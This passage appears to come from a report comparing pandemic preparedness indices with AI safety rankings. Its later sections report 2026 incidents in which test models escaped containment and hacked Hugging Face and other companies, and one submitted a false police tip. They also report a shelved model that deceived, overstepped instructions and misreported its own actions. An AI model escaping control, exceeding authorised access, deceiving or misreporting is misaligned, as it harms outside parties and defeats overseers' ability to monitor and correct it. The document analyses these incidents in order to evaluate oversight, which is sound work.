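The figure of 26.7 applies only to that hypothetical country, because the researchers took the cube root of excess deaths before fitting their model. In the same model, a country at the non-island average of 193 would have about 42 fewer deaths per 100,000. An earlier version of the analysis, which used the 2021 scores and no cube root, produced an estimate of about 54 fewer deaths for a ten-point higher score, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

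That earlier version also reported simple correlations of −0.53 for non-islands and −0.17 for islands. Islands scored only about four points lower than other countries on average, so including them can't have done much to reverse the overall correlation. They more likely weakened it by adding countries whose results had little to do with their scores.

Separating the islands makes sense, since closing a border is a real defence that most countries can't easily copy. But the study does not settle the dispute about death estimates, because its own came from the Global Burden of Disease study, which IHME coordinates. Although the method was newer and combined six models of normal mortality, the strongest results in favour of the index still depend on one institute's estimates.

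Europe's death records are good enough that researchers have to model much less, so they provide a partial check. Among the 20 countries in *Another Look*, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was −0.69 in July 2021. A real association therefore seems likely, at least in that region. It is harder to say whether preparedness caused it, because the countries with high scores were also richer.

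### Trust, corruption and effective government

In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in *The Lancet*, Bollyky, Hulland, Barber and colleagues (2022) examined preparedness scores alongside measures of trust and corruption in 177 countries, using data up to the end of September 2021. They used estimates of all infections, not just reported cases, and looked separately at how many people caught the virus and how many of those died. After adjusting for factors such as age, they found that preparedness indices were "not meaningfully associated" with either outcome.

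Trust predicted infections better than preparedness scores did. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption. If the association with trust were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented about 13% of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented about 40%. These are large effects, but researchers can't easily use a survey to separate trust from its causes, such as a government that has handled earlier crises well.

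The makers of the GHS Index had reached a similar conclusion about what it was missing. In *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security Index*, Rose, Paterra and colleagues studied excess deaths in 112 to 128 countries at four points during the first 500 days. By day 500, each additional point on a 100-point scale of freedom from corruption was associated with 3.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 people. Social cohesion was also associated with fewer deaths, as was being an island, with 121 fewer per 100,000.

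Some of the index's indicators had the wrong sign in this analysis. At 100 days, countries that scored higher for rehearsing their response plans had slightly more deaths, and so did those with lower political and security risk. These results don't show that drills or stable governments increase deaths, because the researchers put many overlapping variables into one model and removed indicators step by step until about two thirds of the coefficients were significant. When a model contains variables that tend to go together, such as corruption and political risk, the coefficient for one can reflect the effects of both, while the other gets a misleading sign.

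Ledesma and colleagues avoided this in 2023 by testing each indicator in a separate regression. In those regressions, lower political and security risk was associated with fewer deaths, as expected. The estimate for rehearsing plans also pointed towards fewer deaths, but it was too imprecise to count as evidence either way. Public confidence in the government was still associated with fewer deaths after they controlled for income, but trust in medical advice was not.

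Their figures for the index's separate parts are stronger evidence against using a single score. The table shows each part's correlation with the age-adjusted mortality ratio before any control for income.

| Score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Whole GHS Index | −0.39 |
| Risk environment | −0.59 |
| Government effectiveness (one item within risk environment) | −0.60 |
| Rapid response | −0.34 |
| Prevention | −0.32 |
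| Health system | −0.29 |
| Detection and reporting | −0.25 |
| International norms | −0.21 |

Squaring these correlations shows that government effectiveness alone accounts for 36% of the variation, while the whole index, which includes dozens of other indicators, accounts for 15%. Adding measures of laboratories, plans and treaties therefore made the index a worse predictor of deaths than government effectiveness alone. Those capacities may still be necessary, and an indicator can be useful for planning even if it doesn't predict deaths in one pandemic.

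Boyd and colleagues also found that the risk environment category had the strongest association with fewer deaths among non-islands. They point out that the Joint External Evaluation has no such category. Of the AI indices, GIRAI comes closest, with its pillar for general conditions in the country. The COVID-19 findings give some support for including such a pillar, but they don't show that the same conditions would matter as much in an AI emergency.

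### What remains after income

Income could explain the association even if preparedness had no effect. Rich countries can afford the laboratories and trained staff that raise a score, and they can also afford vaccines, intensive care and wages for people who stay at home. Across 20 European countries, national income per person had a correlation of −0.71 with excess deaths, compared with −0.69 for the GHS Index. That difference is not meaningful with so few countries, but it does mean that a ranking by income would have tracked excess deaths as well as the index did.

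In the 2023 study of 183 countries, controlling for income reduced the estimated benefit of five more points on the index from 0.29 to 0.21, so about three quarters of the association remained. That result depends on how well the model adjusted for income. The researchers appear to have used income per person in plain dollars, which treats a rise from $1,000 to $11,000 the same as a rise from $50,000 to $60,000, although the first probably changes a health system far more. If the model adjusted too little for income differences among poor countries, the 0.21 still includes some of the effect of income.

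In 2024, Dieleman, Hulland, Bollyky and colleagues published a letter whose title said that such assessments "must properly account for national income". Hulland and Bollyky had also led the *Lancet* study. The index's defenders responded in *Authors' reply to 'assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures'*. In the same month, they published a study with a better control, the logarithm of average income over the five years before the pandemic, which counts a doubling of income the same at any level. The table of stepwise corrections comes from that study, so its estimates of 16% and 10% fewer deaths already include the stricter adjustment.

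The same study compared countries within each of the World Bank's income groups. A 10% higher score was associated with age-adjusted death rates 10% lower in the low-income group, 22% lower in the lower-middle-income group, 9% lower in the upper-middle-income group and 13% lower in the high-income group. No single group's result is conclusive, because the groups are small and every confidence interval includes zero. But higher scores went with lower death rates in all four groups, which would be a little surprising if income were the whole explanation.

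Preparedness is therefore probably associated to some degree with fewer deaths, beyond what income explains. The evidence is weaker than the most favourable studies suggest, because their results depend on IHME's estimates and disappear with the two main alternatives. There is now little reason to believe the original claim that countries with high scores did worse. Even with the less favourable estimates, the association is close to zero once researchers adjust for age.

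### How far apart two countries must be

A correlation of −0.39 leaves a lot of scatter. If the scores and mortality ratios followed bell curves, the country with the higher score would have the lower age-adjusted mortality in about 63% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% by chance. With the correlation of −0.53 among non-islands, it would be about 68%. Neither percentage is adjusted for income, so preparedness accounts for only part of the improvement over chance.

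Most arguments about rankings concern countries whose scores are much closer than those of a random pair. Countries five points apart on the GHS Index can be many places apart in the ranking, but after controlling for income, that gap is associated with a difference of only 0.21 in the mortality ratio. Actual ratios ranged from −0.33, for a country with fewer deaths than in normal times, to 14.3. A 30-point gap would be associated with a difference of about 1.3, which is large enough to matter even with so much scatter. The evidence gives some support for distinguishing the best-prepared countries from the worst-prepared, but almost none for distinguishing 10th place from 20th.

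The scores were least useful at the top of the ranking. The United States ranked first, but its age-adjusted mortality ratio was the 41st lowest among the 57 high-income countries that Ledesma and colleagues studied.

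## Inquiries into why highly ranked countries did badly

In mid-2020, the top two countries in the GHS Index, the United States and the United Kingdom, were struggling to contain COVID-19, while Vietnam, ranked 50th, was finding only a handful of cases a day. Such early comparisons can mislead, but a close study of one country, unlike a correlation, can show, for example, whether its government failed to use the laboratories, plans and staff it had or never had enough of them.

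### American strengths and weaknesses

The United States ranked first in four of the index's six categories and 19th in risk environment, its weakest, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* (2019). It did much worse on some individual indicators, ranking 175th of 195 countries on access to healthcare and 75th on hospital beds, and scoring zero for public confidence in the government.

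These weaknesses hardly affected the total. The GHS Index's 2021 country profiles, *United States of America* and *United Kingdom*, give scores for the seven indicators in the health system category.

| Indicator (2021 edition) | United States | United Kingdom | World average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity in clinics and hospitals | 70.5 | 65.1 | 30.0 |
| Supply chain | 72.2 | 61.1 | 28.5 |
| Deploying medicines and staff | 50.0 | 50.0 | 10.3 |
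| Access to healthcare | 33.5 | 52.2 | 55.2 |
| Communication with health workers | 100 | 50.0 | 10.8 |
| Infection control | 100 | 100 | 40.5 |
| Testing and approving new medicines | 100 | 100 | 45.1 |
| **Category score** | **75.2** | **68.3** | **31.5** |

The category score is the plain average of the seven scores, so three perfect scores more than make up for poor access to healthcare. If the six categories also count equally, raising the US score for access to healthcare to the world average would add only half a point to the country's total.

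Some of the high scores reflected real strengths. Both countries authorised vaccines before the end of 2020, which required the ability to test and approve new medicines that the index had credited them with. But the index's makers acknowledged in 2020 that ineffective federal leadership and an inability to use other capacities might have prevented a coordinated American response. This explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient for the makers because it blames politicians and leaves the capacity scores intact. Examples of specific capacities that went unused would make it more convincing.

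The index also missed much of what happened below the national level. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* (2020) explains that the index used public information about national capacities and did not consider testing and implementation by the states. This was a large omission, since the age-adjusted death rate in the worst-hit state was 5.4 times that in the least affected, according to *Another Look*. The states also differed in other ways, such as their residents' health, but a single national score could not reflect any of this variation.

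### Britain's plan for influenza

The best evidence about a highly ranked country comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which could compel the government to hand over documents. Its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the United Kingdom had been "ill prepared", although people at home and abroad had considered it one of the world's best-prepared countries. The GHS Index had ranked it first for rapid response.

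Hallett, the former judge who chairs the inquiry, argues that anyone who heard Britain was prepared should have asked "prepared for what?" The only possible answer was that it was prepared to carry out its 2011 strategy for pandemic influenza. That strategy treated a large outbreak as inevitable and aimed to manage casualties rather than stop the virus from spreading. The government effectively abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived. Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, called the strategy "woefully inadequate".

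Officials had already been warned. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadlier coronavirus than the one that causes COVID-19. It produced 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a study of quarantine and a briefing on South Korea's MERS outbreak the year before. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and although it carried out some of them in part, it did not finish the South Korean briefing or the planning for quarantine. South Korea had built up its laboratories and isolation wards in response to MERS, and was able to find and isolate COVID-19 cases quickly in January 2020.

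In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic. It found that British plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Four months later, ministers met to discuss the exercise, but nobody mentioned that conclusion. They set up a board to make improvements, but it did not meet for a year from November 2018, while the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, work on 14 of the exercise's 22 detailed lessons was still incomplete.

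Hallett says that the United Kingdom "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The problem seems to have been worse than that, because the Cygnus exercise showed that the country was unprepared even for influenza, the threat it had planned for.

Britain had a system for dealing with dangerous infections, but it was very small. Public Health England, the national public health agency, planned for outbreaks of a few hundred cases. Four specialist centres for airborne diseases had eight beds between them. Britain could trace contacts and isolate patients in 2019, so an index that measured only whether a country could do these things would have been right to give it credit. More importantly, it had no system that could expand to do this for hundreds of thousands of people. In this respect, Britain did badly because it had never built enough capacity, rather than because it failed to use what it had.

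Two former ministers told the inquiry that planning for a no-deal Brexit had helped the pandemic response, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy. The same planning had increased stocks of critical medicines and improved officials' knowledge of supply chains. The ministers had an interest in defending that work, but it shows that general capacity can be useful in an unexpected emergency.

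The inquiry's second report, from November 2025, found that the response of the United Kingdom's four governments was often "too little, too late", according to NEN's *COVID verdict*. The report concluded that lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do. A preparedness score compiled in 2019 could not have captured those political decisions.

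### Whether the ranking made Britain complacent

Hallett warns that global indices can give countries "misplaced confidence", and suggests that the GHS Index may explain some of the assurances Hancock received. Her report also wrongly says that the index came from Harvard University and that the World Health Organization (WHO) had adopted it. Busy ministers could easily make the same mistake of thinking a ranking has more official backing than it does.

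But the ranking can't have caused most of the neglect, because it came out only in October 2019. By then the influenza strategy was eight years old, the lessons of Alice and Cygnus had gone unheeded for three years, and the board had stopped meeting. In 2018, a government strategy had described Britain as "globally renowned" for its preparedness planning. The index therefore confirmed an opinion that British officials already held, and could at most have made it harder to challenge in the few months before the pandemic.

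Many witnesses blamed groupthink, in which members of a group come to think alike and stop questioning one another. Two rejected this explanation, and one of them, Claas Kirchhelle, an expert on public health structures, said the weaknesses had been well known but nobody had acted on the warnings. The two explanations call for different remedies. Outside critics can help when nobody has noticed a problem, but when officials have noticed it and moved on to something else, someone has to make them finish the work.

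### Vietnam's early success

Vietnam became the usual example of a country that the rankings had underestimated. In 2020 Think Global Health, a website published by the Council on Foreign Relations, noted that Vietnam ranked 50th on the GHS Index, 59th on the Joint External Evaluation and 104th on universal health coverage, yet had been among the more successful countries at containing the virus. The website concluded that a high rank was not sufficient for success and apparently not necessary either.

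However, Vietnam's score of 49.1 on the index was well above average and put it in roughly the top quarter of countries. At most, Vietnam is a counterexample to the idea that the differences between 1st, 2nd and 50th place reliably predict results, not to the idea that preparation helps.

The index also left out factors that may have helped Vietnam. The country had dealt with SARS, another coronavirus, in 2003, and its government was willing to impose very strict controls, including prison sentences of up to five years for breaking quarantine. These factors are hard to separate from each other or from luck. Harsh penalties would also be strange to reward in an index, since a government can use them for other purposes.

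How successful Vietnam's pandemic response looks depends on when it is assessed. Daily cases stayed mostly in single digits until April 2021, but the measures that had worked against the original virus were not enough against the more contagious Delta variant. By September, daily cases exceeded 13,000, despite a lockdown in Ho Chi Minh City that was among the strictest in the world. *Another Look* compares early assessments like Vietnam's to judging a castle's defences before anyone has seriously attacked it. Delaying a large outbreak was still valuable, because by 2021 vaccines existed and doctors knew more about the disease.

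### The Independent Panel's criticism

Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, chaired the Independent Panel, which carried out an international review requested by the WHO's member states. Its report, *COVID-19* (2021), considered three kinds of preparedness measure: governments' self-assessments, the Joint External Evaluation and the GHS Index. The panel concluded that none of them had predicted how countries would perform relative to each other. In its view, they had given too little weight to political leadership, trust in government institutions, and the ability to respond quickly and adapt.

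The Panel claimed that the rankings had failed to predict performance, and illustrated this with a chart, adapted from Think Global Health, that compared countries' evaluation scores with their COVID-19 death rates. The chart adjusted for age but counted only reported deaths, and only those in the 50 days after each country's first. The Panel's claim was too confident, because later studies found results more favourable to the rankings, though those results are disputed.

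The Panel's criticism of what the measures left out has held up better, given later findings on trust and effective government. It called for measures of how a system works under real stress, including where coordination and decision-making might break down. The British case supports this, because ministers, officials and advisers all had formal roles in preparing for a pandemic but between them left most of the known problems unsolved.

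### The makers' defence

The GHS Index team replied to critics in 2020 that its scores "cannot and do not predict" how countries will respond to an outbreak. They said the index records whether capacities exist and helps governments find gaps, but a country that has a capacity may not use it well. They also pointed out that the index had identified several American weaknesses in advance, including poor access to healthcare and low confidence in the government.

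This defence is partly convincing, since nobody could expect researchers in 2019 to foresee every decision that a president or prime minister would make. But a government has reason to fill gaps in its capacity, and so raise its score, only if doing so makes a good response more likely. The makers must therefore claim at least that, of two otherwise similar countries, the one with the higher score will usually cope better. The later research gives that claim some support.

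The defence is a much weaker justification for the overall rank. A government looking for gaps needs the separate indicators, since the total hid weaknesses like poor access to healthcare in the United States. The Joint External Evaluation identifies gaps without ranking countries. The index's makers advise researchers to use more detailed scores instead of relying on the total.

Index makers also defend ranking on other grounds. They say it attracts the media, puts pressure on countries near the bottom and reveals countries that do surprisingly well with few resources. None of this helps a country near the top, which may take its position as a sign that it has little left to do. Index makers have also sometimes treated rank as a sign of how a country could be expected to perform, not just as a summary of its capacities. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote that the top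 spot meant the United States "should be well-positioned" to model best practices and help other countries in an emergency.

The index's most accurate message in 2019 was that no country was prepared. This was the main finding of Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Prepared* (2019), which also advised countries to test their capacities at least once a year. The finding did not depend on the ranking because it came from comparing countries with a standard.

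### Changes in the 2021 edition

For the 2021 edition, the makers planned more than 20 new questions. Several covered weaknesses the pandemic had exposed in countries' ability to expand testing, maintain supply chains, counter misinformation and use measures like social distancing. They also planned to add contact tracing and reconsider some weights.

The 2021 edition also includes recalculated 2019 scores, so that readers can compare the two editions. The original American score for capacity in clinics and hospitals was 60.4, while the recalculated one is 70.6. Anyone who compared the original figure with the 2021 score of 70.5 would wrongly see an improvement of ten points.

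Britain, which ranked first for rapid response in 2019, scored only 64.8 out of 100 in that category in 2021. The American health system scored 75.2 in both the recalculated 2019 results and the 2021 edition, so the first two years of the pandemic did not change its score. This is consistent with the makers' aim of recording what a country has, not how well it performs. The six American category scores for 2021 average 75.9, almost twice the world average of 38.9. The new questions filled some of the index's gaps, but a country could still get a high total despite a serious weakness.

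### How much could be hindsight

The British evidence on unfinished work is the least vulnerable to hindsight, because officials wrote down the problems years before the pandemic. Even so, the people conducting an inquiry know which of many past warnings turned out to matter. Hallett accepts that it was reasonable to give priority to influenza, the most predictable threat. She also agrees with two expert witnesses that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully prepared for an epidemic of this size from an unknown virus. But she objects that planning for influenza had effectively shut out everything else.

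Explanations based on leadership are easier to invent afterwards, because people call the same strict policy decisive or reckless depending on whether cases stay low. Vietnam's reputation depended partly on when people wrote about it. The explanation based on trust has better evidence, since the index had recorded low confidence in the American government before the pandemic, and trust was linked to fewer infections across many countries. But the American case alone can't show how many deaths greater trust would have prevented.

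All three countries also drew attention because their results seemed to contradict their ranks. A highly ranked country that did well is less likely to prompt an investigation, although it too may have had idle laboratories, outdated plans and overconfident ministers. To find out which of these problems cause failure, investigators would have to look for them in countries chosen regardless of how well they did.

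## Incidents, drills and audits as direct evidence of preparedness

COVID-19 let researchers compare preparedness scores with deaths in nearly 200 countries. Nobody can do the same for AI yet because no AI accident has struck many countries at once. Several alarming incidents occurred in 2026, but the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the damage from the main ones as apparently limited. These incidents still show what labs and governments did under pressure.

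### Obstacles to a test against results

In a pandemic, most of the people a government fails to protect live in its own country, but an AI accident can do most of its harm outside the company that caused it. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a Chinese open-source model then helped with the defence. A study that compared each company's grade with the harm it suffered would count this accident against Hugging Face, which the Future of Life Institute does not grade, rather than against OpenAI.

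Nine labs are also too few for statistics. With nine labs, Spearman's formula for the rank correlation becomes

ρ = 1 − (sum of d²) / 120

where d is again the difference between two ranks, here a lab's rank in the index and its rank on some measure of results. By chance alone, ρ would be at least 0.7 in either direction slightly less than 5% of the time, so 0.7 is the usual threshold for significance. To reach it, the squared differences can add up to no more than 36. In a study of 183 countries, a correlation of about 0.15 would be enough.

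A real but moderate relationship would therefore probably be missed. If the true correlation between lab grades and results were 0.5, a sample of nine labs would give a significant result only about one time in five. Waiting for more incidents would make each lab's record more precise, but there would still be only nine labs. Adding earlier editions of the index would not help much, since they mostly grade the same companies.

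### What incident counts measure

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares two databases of AI incidents from around the world. Human editors at the AI Incident Database check each submission against a definition. The database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, rising to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to collect incidents from news stories in many languages. It recorded 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

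Incident counts therefore depend heavily on how people look for incidents. Stanford HAI warns that the human-edited database favours English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD monitor has broader coverage, but its entries are a poor basis for counting accidents per company. For example, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combines incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in a single entry with an AI-written summary. The entry is dated August, although the attack on Hugging Face took place in July.

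Even a perfect search of the news would find only what journalists had heard about. The number of recorded incidents is roughly

amount of use × incidents per user × share that becomes public

An index that lowers a country's score for recorded incidents, as GIAIS does, can penalise a country for having a free press and using AI heavily. Suppose country A has ten million AI users and one incident a year per 100,000 users, and its press reports 60% of them. Country B has one million users and three incidents a year per 100,000, but its press reports only 10%. A has 100 incidents a year, of which 60 are recorded, and B has 30, of which three are recorded. A therefore has 20 times as many recorded incidents as B, even though its incident rate per user is a third of B's.

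Surveys don't rely on press coverage, but they do rely on businesses noticing their own incidents. In a survey of businesses by the AI Index and McKinsey, the share that reported any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the AI Incident Database grew by 55%. However, among the businesses that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. These businesses may have had more incidents or become better at noticing them.

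Incident data help describe which kinds of harm are becoming more common and which safeguards failed. They can't support a ranking, because a government or lab can lower its count by looking less carefully. A pass mark of "no more than five incidents a year" would have the same fault.

### The 2026 incidents and the lab grades

*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers incidents at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, the top four companies in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 ranking. If incidents were unrelated to grades, the chance of this match would be one in 126. Taken at face value, this would be statistically significant evidence that better-graded labs are more dangerous.

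That conclusion would repeat the mistake of the early COVID-19 studies. These four labs have some of the most capable models, publish more about their mistakes than most of their rivals, and get closer scrutiny from outside researchers. A lab with weak monitoring could have had the same accidents without knowing it.

The incidents are also not independent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta told one of its models to hack a fictitious company in a test, but the model broke into a real company with the same name. Meta blamed Irregular, a contractor that had wrongly given the model internet access. Anthropic said that the same misconfiguration by Irregular caused three incidents in which its own models hacked outside companies. A simple count would give Meta one incident and Anthropic three, but all four had a common cause, so the difference is almost no evidence of which lab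 is safer.

How a lab found out about an accident is more informative than how many it had. OpenAI's staff did not realise that their models had broken out until Hugging Face disclosed that it had been hacked. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face had by then detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself. Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free* reports that Anthropic said it had discovered its incidents through its own review. This fits the institute's ranking, which puts Anthropic above OpenAI, but it compares only two labs and relies partly on Anthropic's account of itself.

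The timing makes the Hugging Face attack a fair test of OpenAI's grades, since the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The institute had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. The attack then happened during a test. A lab can evidently choose its tests well but fail to contain the model while running them, and the risk assessment grade mostly reflects the choice of tests. OpenAI concluded that it needed better monitoring during internal testing.

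The institute's written comments held up better than the grade. It had advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before that use became widespread, and what went wrong was close to what this advice was meant to prevent. It also gave no company more than a D+ in the domain that includes internal monitoring. Like the GHS Index's finding that no country was prepared, these low grades were a useful warning regardless of how the companies ranked.

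Later disclosures could make OpenAI look much worse than the other labs. In November 2026, California sued the company over the attack and other incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company ignored obvious signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. Nobody can tell whether 80 is a high number until other labs have to count losses of control in the same way.

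### The model that OpenAI withheld

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which was planned for October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story, attributed the decision to concerns researchers had raised during internal testing. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that the model could fail to report its own actions accurately.

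This is evidence of both weak alignment and a working safeguard. OpenAI's training methods produced a model that did not meet the company's own standard, but the company caught the problem in testing and its managers gave up a planned launch as a result. Their decision is stronger evidence of preparedness than most written commitments, because OpenAI's leadership has the power to override its safety advisers and had a commercial reason to do so.

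It is much harder to say how the decision should affect OpenAI's position relative to other labs. A lab that has never withheld a model may have safer models, or its tests may be too weak to find anything. If an index gave points for withholding models, a lab could announce that it had held back one it never meant to sell, and deducting points for failed tests would give labs a reason to test less. The decision belongs in a profile of OpenAI, along with what the tests measured and whether the company set the threshold beforehand.

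The safeguard also only stops a dangerous model from reaching customers. It doesn't cover testing, which is when two models, one of them unreleased, attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). If that model passed the same tests at the same threshold, the safeguard worked as intended, but if the threshold was lower, the cancellation was only a delay.

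After the July attack, labs acted more cautiously in one respect than they had promised to. OpenAI and Anthropic had both weakened their pledges to pause development, but in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, reports that Anthropic also paused some training temporarily. An indicator based on the pledges would not have captured these pauses. However, the pauses were short and voluntary, and they don't show that either company would stop for long while its competitors continued.

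### What the incidents show about governments

Governments also had a few chances to show what they could do. Within days of Anthropic releasing its model Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, the Future of Life Institute notes. The order cited national security and relied on export controls, so reading American AI safety laws would not have revealed how fast the government could act. The order does not show that officials chose the right model to stop. Because it concerned a public release, it is also weak evidence that they could have detected or stopped an accident inside a lab.

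Two incidents in Canada tested the government's ability to detect attacks by AI agents. On 28 May and 9 June, agents made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada. Ortutay reports that Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, informed the Canadian government on 28 September, 111 days after the second attempt. Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, though it said they resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents. People probe government websites all the time, and failing to notice a crude attack on one of them is not a national disaster, but these attempts might have been an early sign of the problem that hit Hugging Face a few weeks later.

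Two or three such cases are too few to rank countries. They are also unevenly distributed, because a government with no frontier lab in its country will rarely have a chance to suspend a model.

### Timing the response to outbreaks

*7-1-7* (Frieden, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simple way to measure public health performance without waiting for a pandemic. A country should detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the public health authorities within one day of detecting it, and complete a set of early response actions, including laboratory confirmation and starting infection control, within the next seven days. Small outbreaks are common, so most countries can collect results every year.

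*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response to public health threats in five countries* (Bochner et al., 2023) applied the target to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda.

| Target | Events that met it |
|---|---|
| Detection within 7 days | 22 of 41 (54%) |
| Notification within 1 day | 29 of 41 (71%) |
| Early response within 7 days | 20 of 41 (49%) |
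| All three | 11 of 41 (27%) |

An index that averaged the first three rows would give a score of 58, although the system worked from start to finish in only about a quarter of cases. Counting only the events that met all three targets avoids this problem, because fast notification then can't make up for slow detection.

The study also recorded the causes of delays. More than half of the obstacles to detection were in clinics and hospitals, while delays in notification and response arose most often at district or state level. Health ministries need this kind of information, which a rank can't provide.

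The 7-1-7 target works well as a pass mark because whether a country meets it doesn't depend on how other countries do. It is much less suitable for ranking. The 41 events average about eight per country, and a country that met the target in four of eight events could have a true success rate anywhere from 16% to 84%, so differences between countries would mostly be noise. More events would help, but a country facing measles and one facing Ebola would still have had different tasks.

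Governments can game the target too. Investigators usually work out when an outbreak began after the fact, and a thorough search may lengthen their own detection time by finding an earlier first case. Outbreaks that nobody detects never enter the data. An outside team could reduce both problems by choosing which events to review and checking the dates against hospital records.

AI incidents also have dates, so regulators could measure labs in the same way, using three intervals: from an agent's first unauthorised action to its detection, from detection to notifying the people affected, and from notification to containment. Some of these intervals were long in 2026. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Ortutay reports that Anthropic made this public on 9 October, 83 days later. The delay did little harm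 because the website had marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it. The 83 days also measure the time to public disclosure, not how soon the police knew. Hugging Face announced its intrusion on 16 July, and five days later it and OpenAI jointly announced that OpenAI's models were responsible.

The right time limits for AI are still unknown. Seven days may be a good target for detecting a virus that passes from person to person, but an AI agent can copy data from many computers in an afternoon. A regulator could collect the intervals first, then set limits once it knows what well-run labs can achieve.

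### Exercises and reviews

A simulation exercise tests people who may never have faced a real emergency. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an invented crisis as the organisers feed them new information. In a full exercise, they also move staff and equipment. In an after-action review, participants in a real event compare what they planned with what they did. The World Health Organization encourages countries to use simulation exercises and after-action reviews alongside its Joint External Evaluation.

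Britain's exercises before COVID-19 showed that officials can learn of real weaknesses from an exercise and still not fix them. Holding an exercise is therefore weak evidence of preparedness. A better indicator would be the share of its lessons that the government has implemented a year or two later.

Exercises for AI incidents are still rare. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held the first federal tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran two in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at a frontier lab, in which participants had little time to act. The main result, according to the institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, was that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind the abilities of current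 and near-future models.

A year later, OpenAI's staff failed to notice that their models had escaped, as that finding would have led one to expect. The warning was general and this is one case in which it proved right, which the institute has an obvious interest in pointing out. Still, two afternoons of role play revealed a weakness that the risk assessment grades did not.

Exercises are easy to rig. Organisers can choose a scenario they know they can handle, tell participants the date in advance, or invite only the most capable staff. If an index gave points for success, governments would have a reason to make their exercises easier, and the exercises would lose their value. Results from different scenarios also aren't comparable, so they belong in a descriptive profile rather than a score. An index could use a pass mark if outsiders wrote a standard scenario and ran it without warning.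 For example, a government might have 24 hours to reach the right person at a lab, obtain the facts and decide whether to order a shutdown.

After-action reviews are useful evidence only if companies are honest in them. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had promised a thorough review with external advisers and oversight from its own Safety and Security Committee. The company has since published a detailed technical report and a separate independent report that it commissioned. But California alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If the allegation is true, a company can publish a review and still conceal a good deal. Lawsuits also give companies a reason to write less down, so a ranking that used reviews to find fault would probably make them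 less candid.

Organisations' ratings of their own incident response are a poor substitute for direct evidence. In the business survey that Stanford HAI reports, the share of organisations that called their response to AI incidents "excellent" fell from 28% in 2024 to 18% in 2025, and the share that saw a need for improvement rose from 13% to 21%. Their responses may have become worse, or harder incidents may have led them to rate themselves more realistically.

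### Joint testing by national institutes

National AI institutes can show their technical ability by testing the same model. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes carried out the first joint exercise of their international network, on Meta's Llama 3.1. They tested its general knowledge, multilingual ability and tendency to invent facts. One aim was to learn how small differences in method change the results, which matters because institutes that can't reproduce each other's findings will struggle to agree on whether a model is dangerous.

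Taking part in joint testing shows that an institute has staff who can run tests, which its existence alone does not show. But an institute could leave the difficult work to others, and institutes that agree on their findings may all have missed the same serious flaw.

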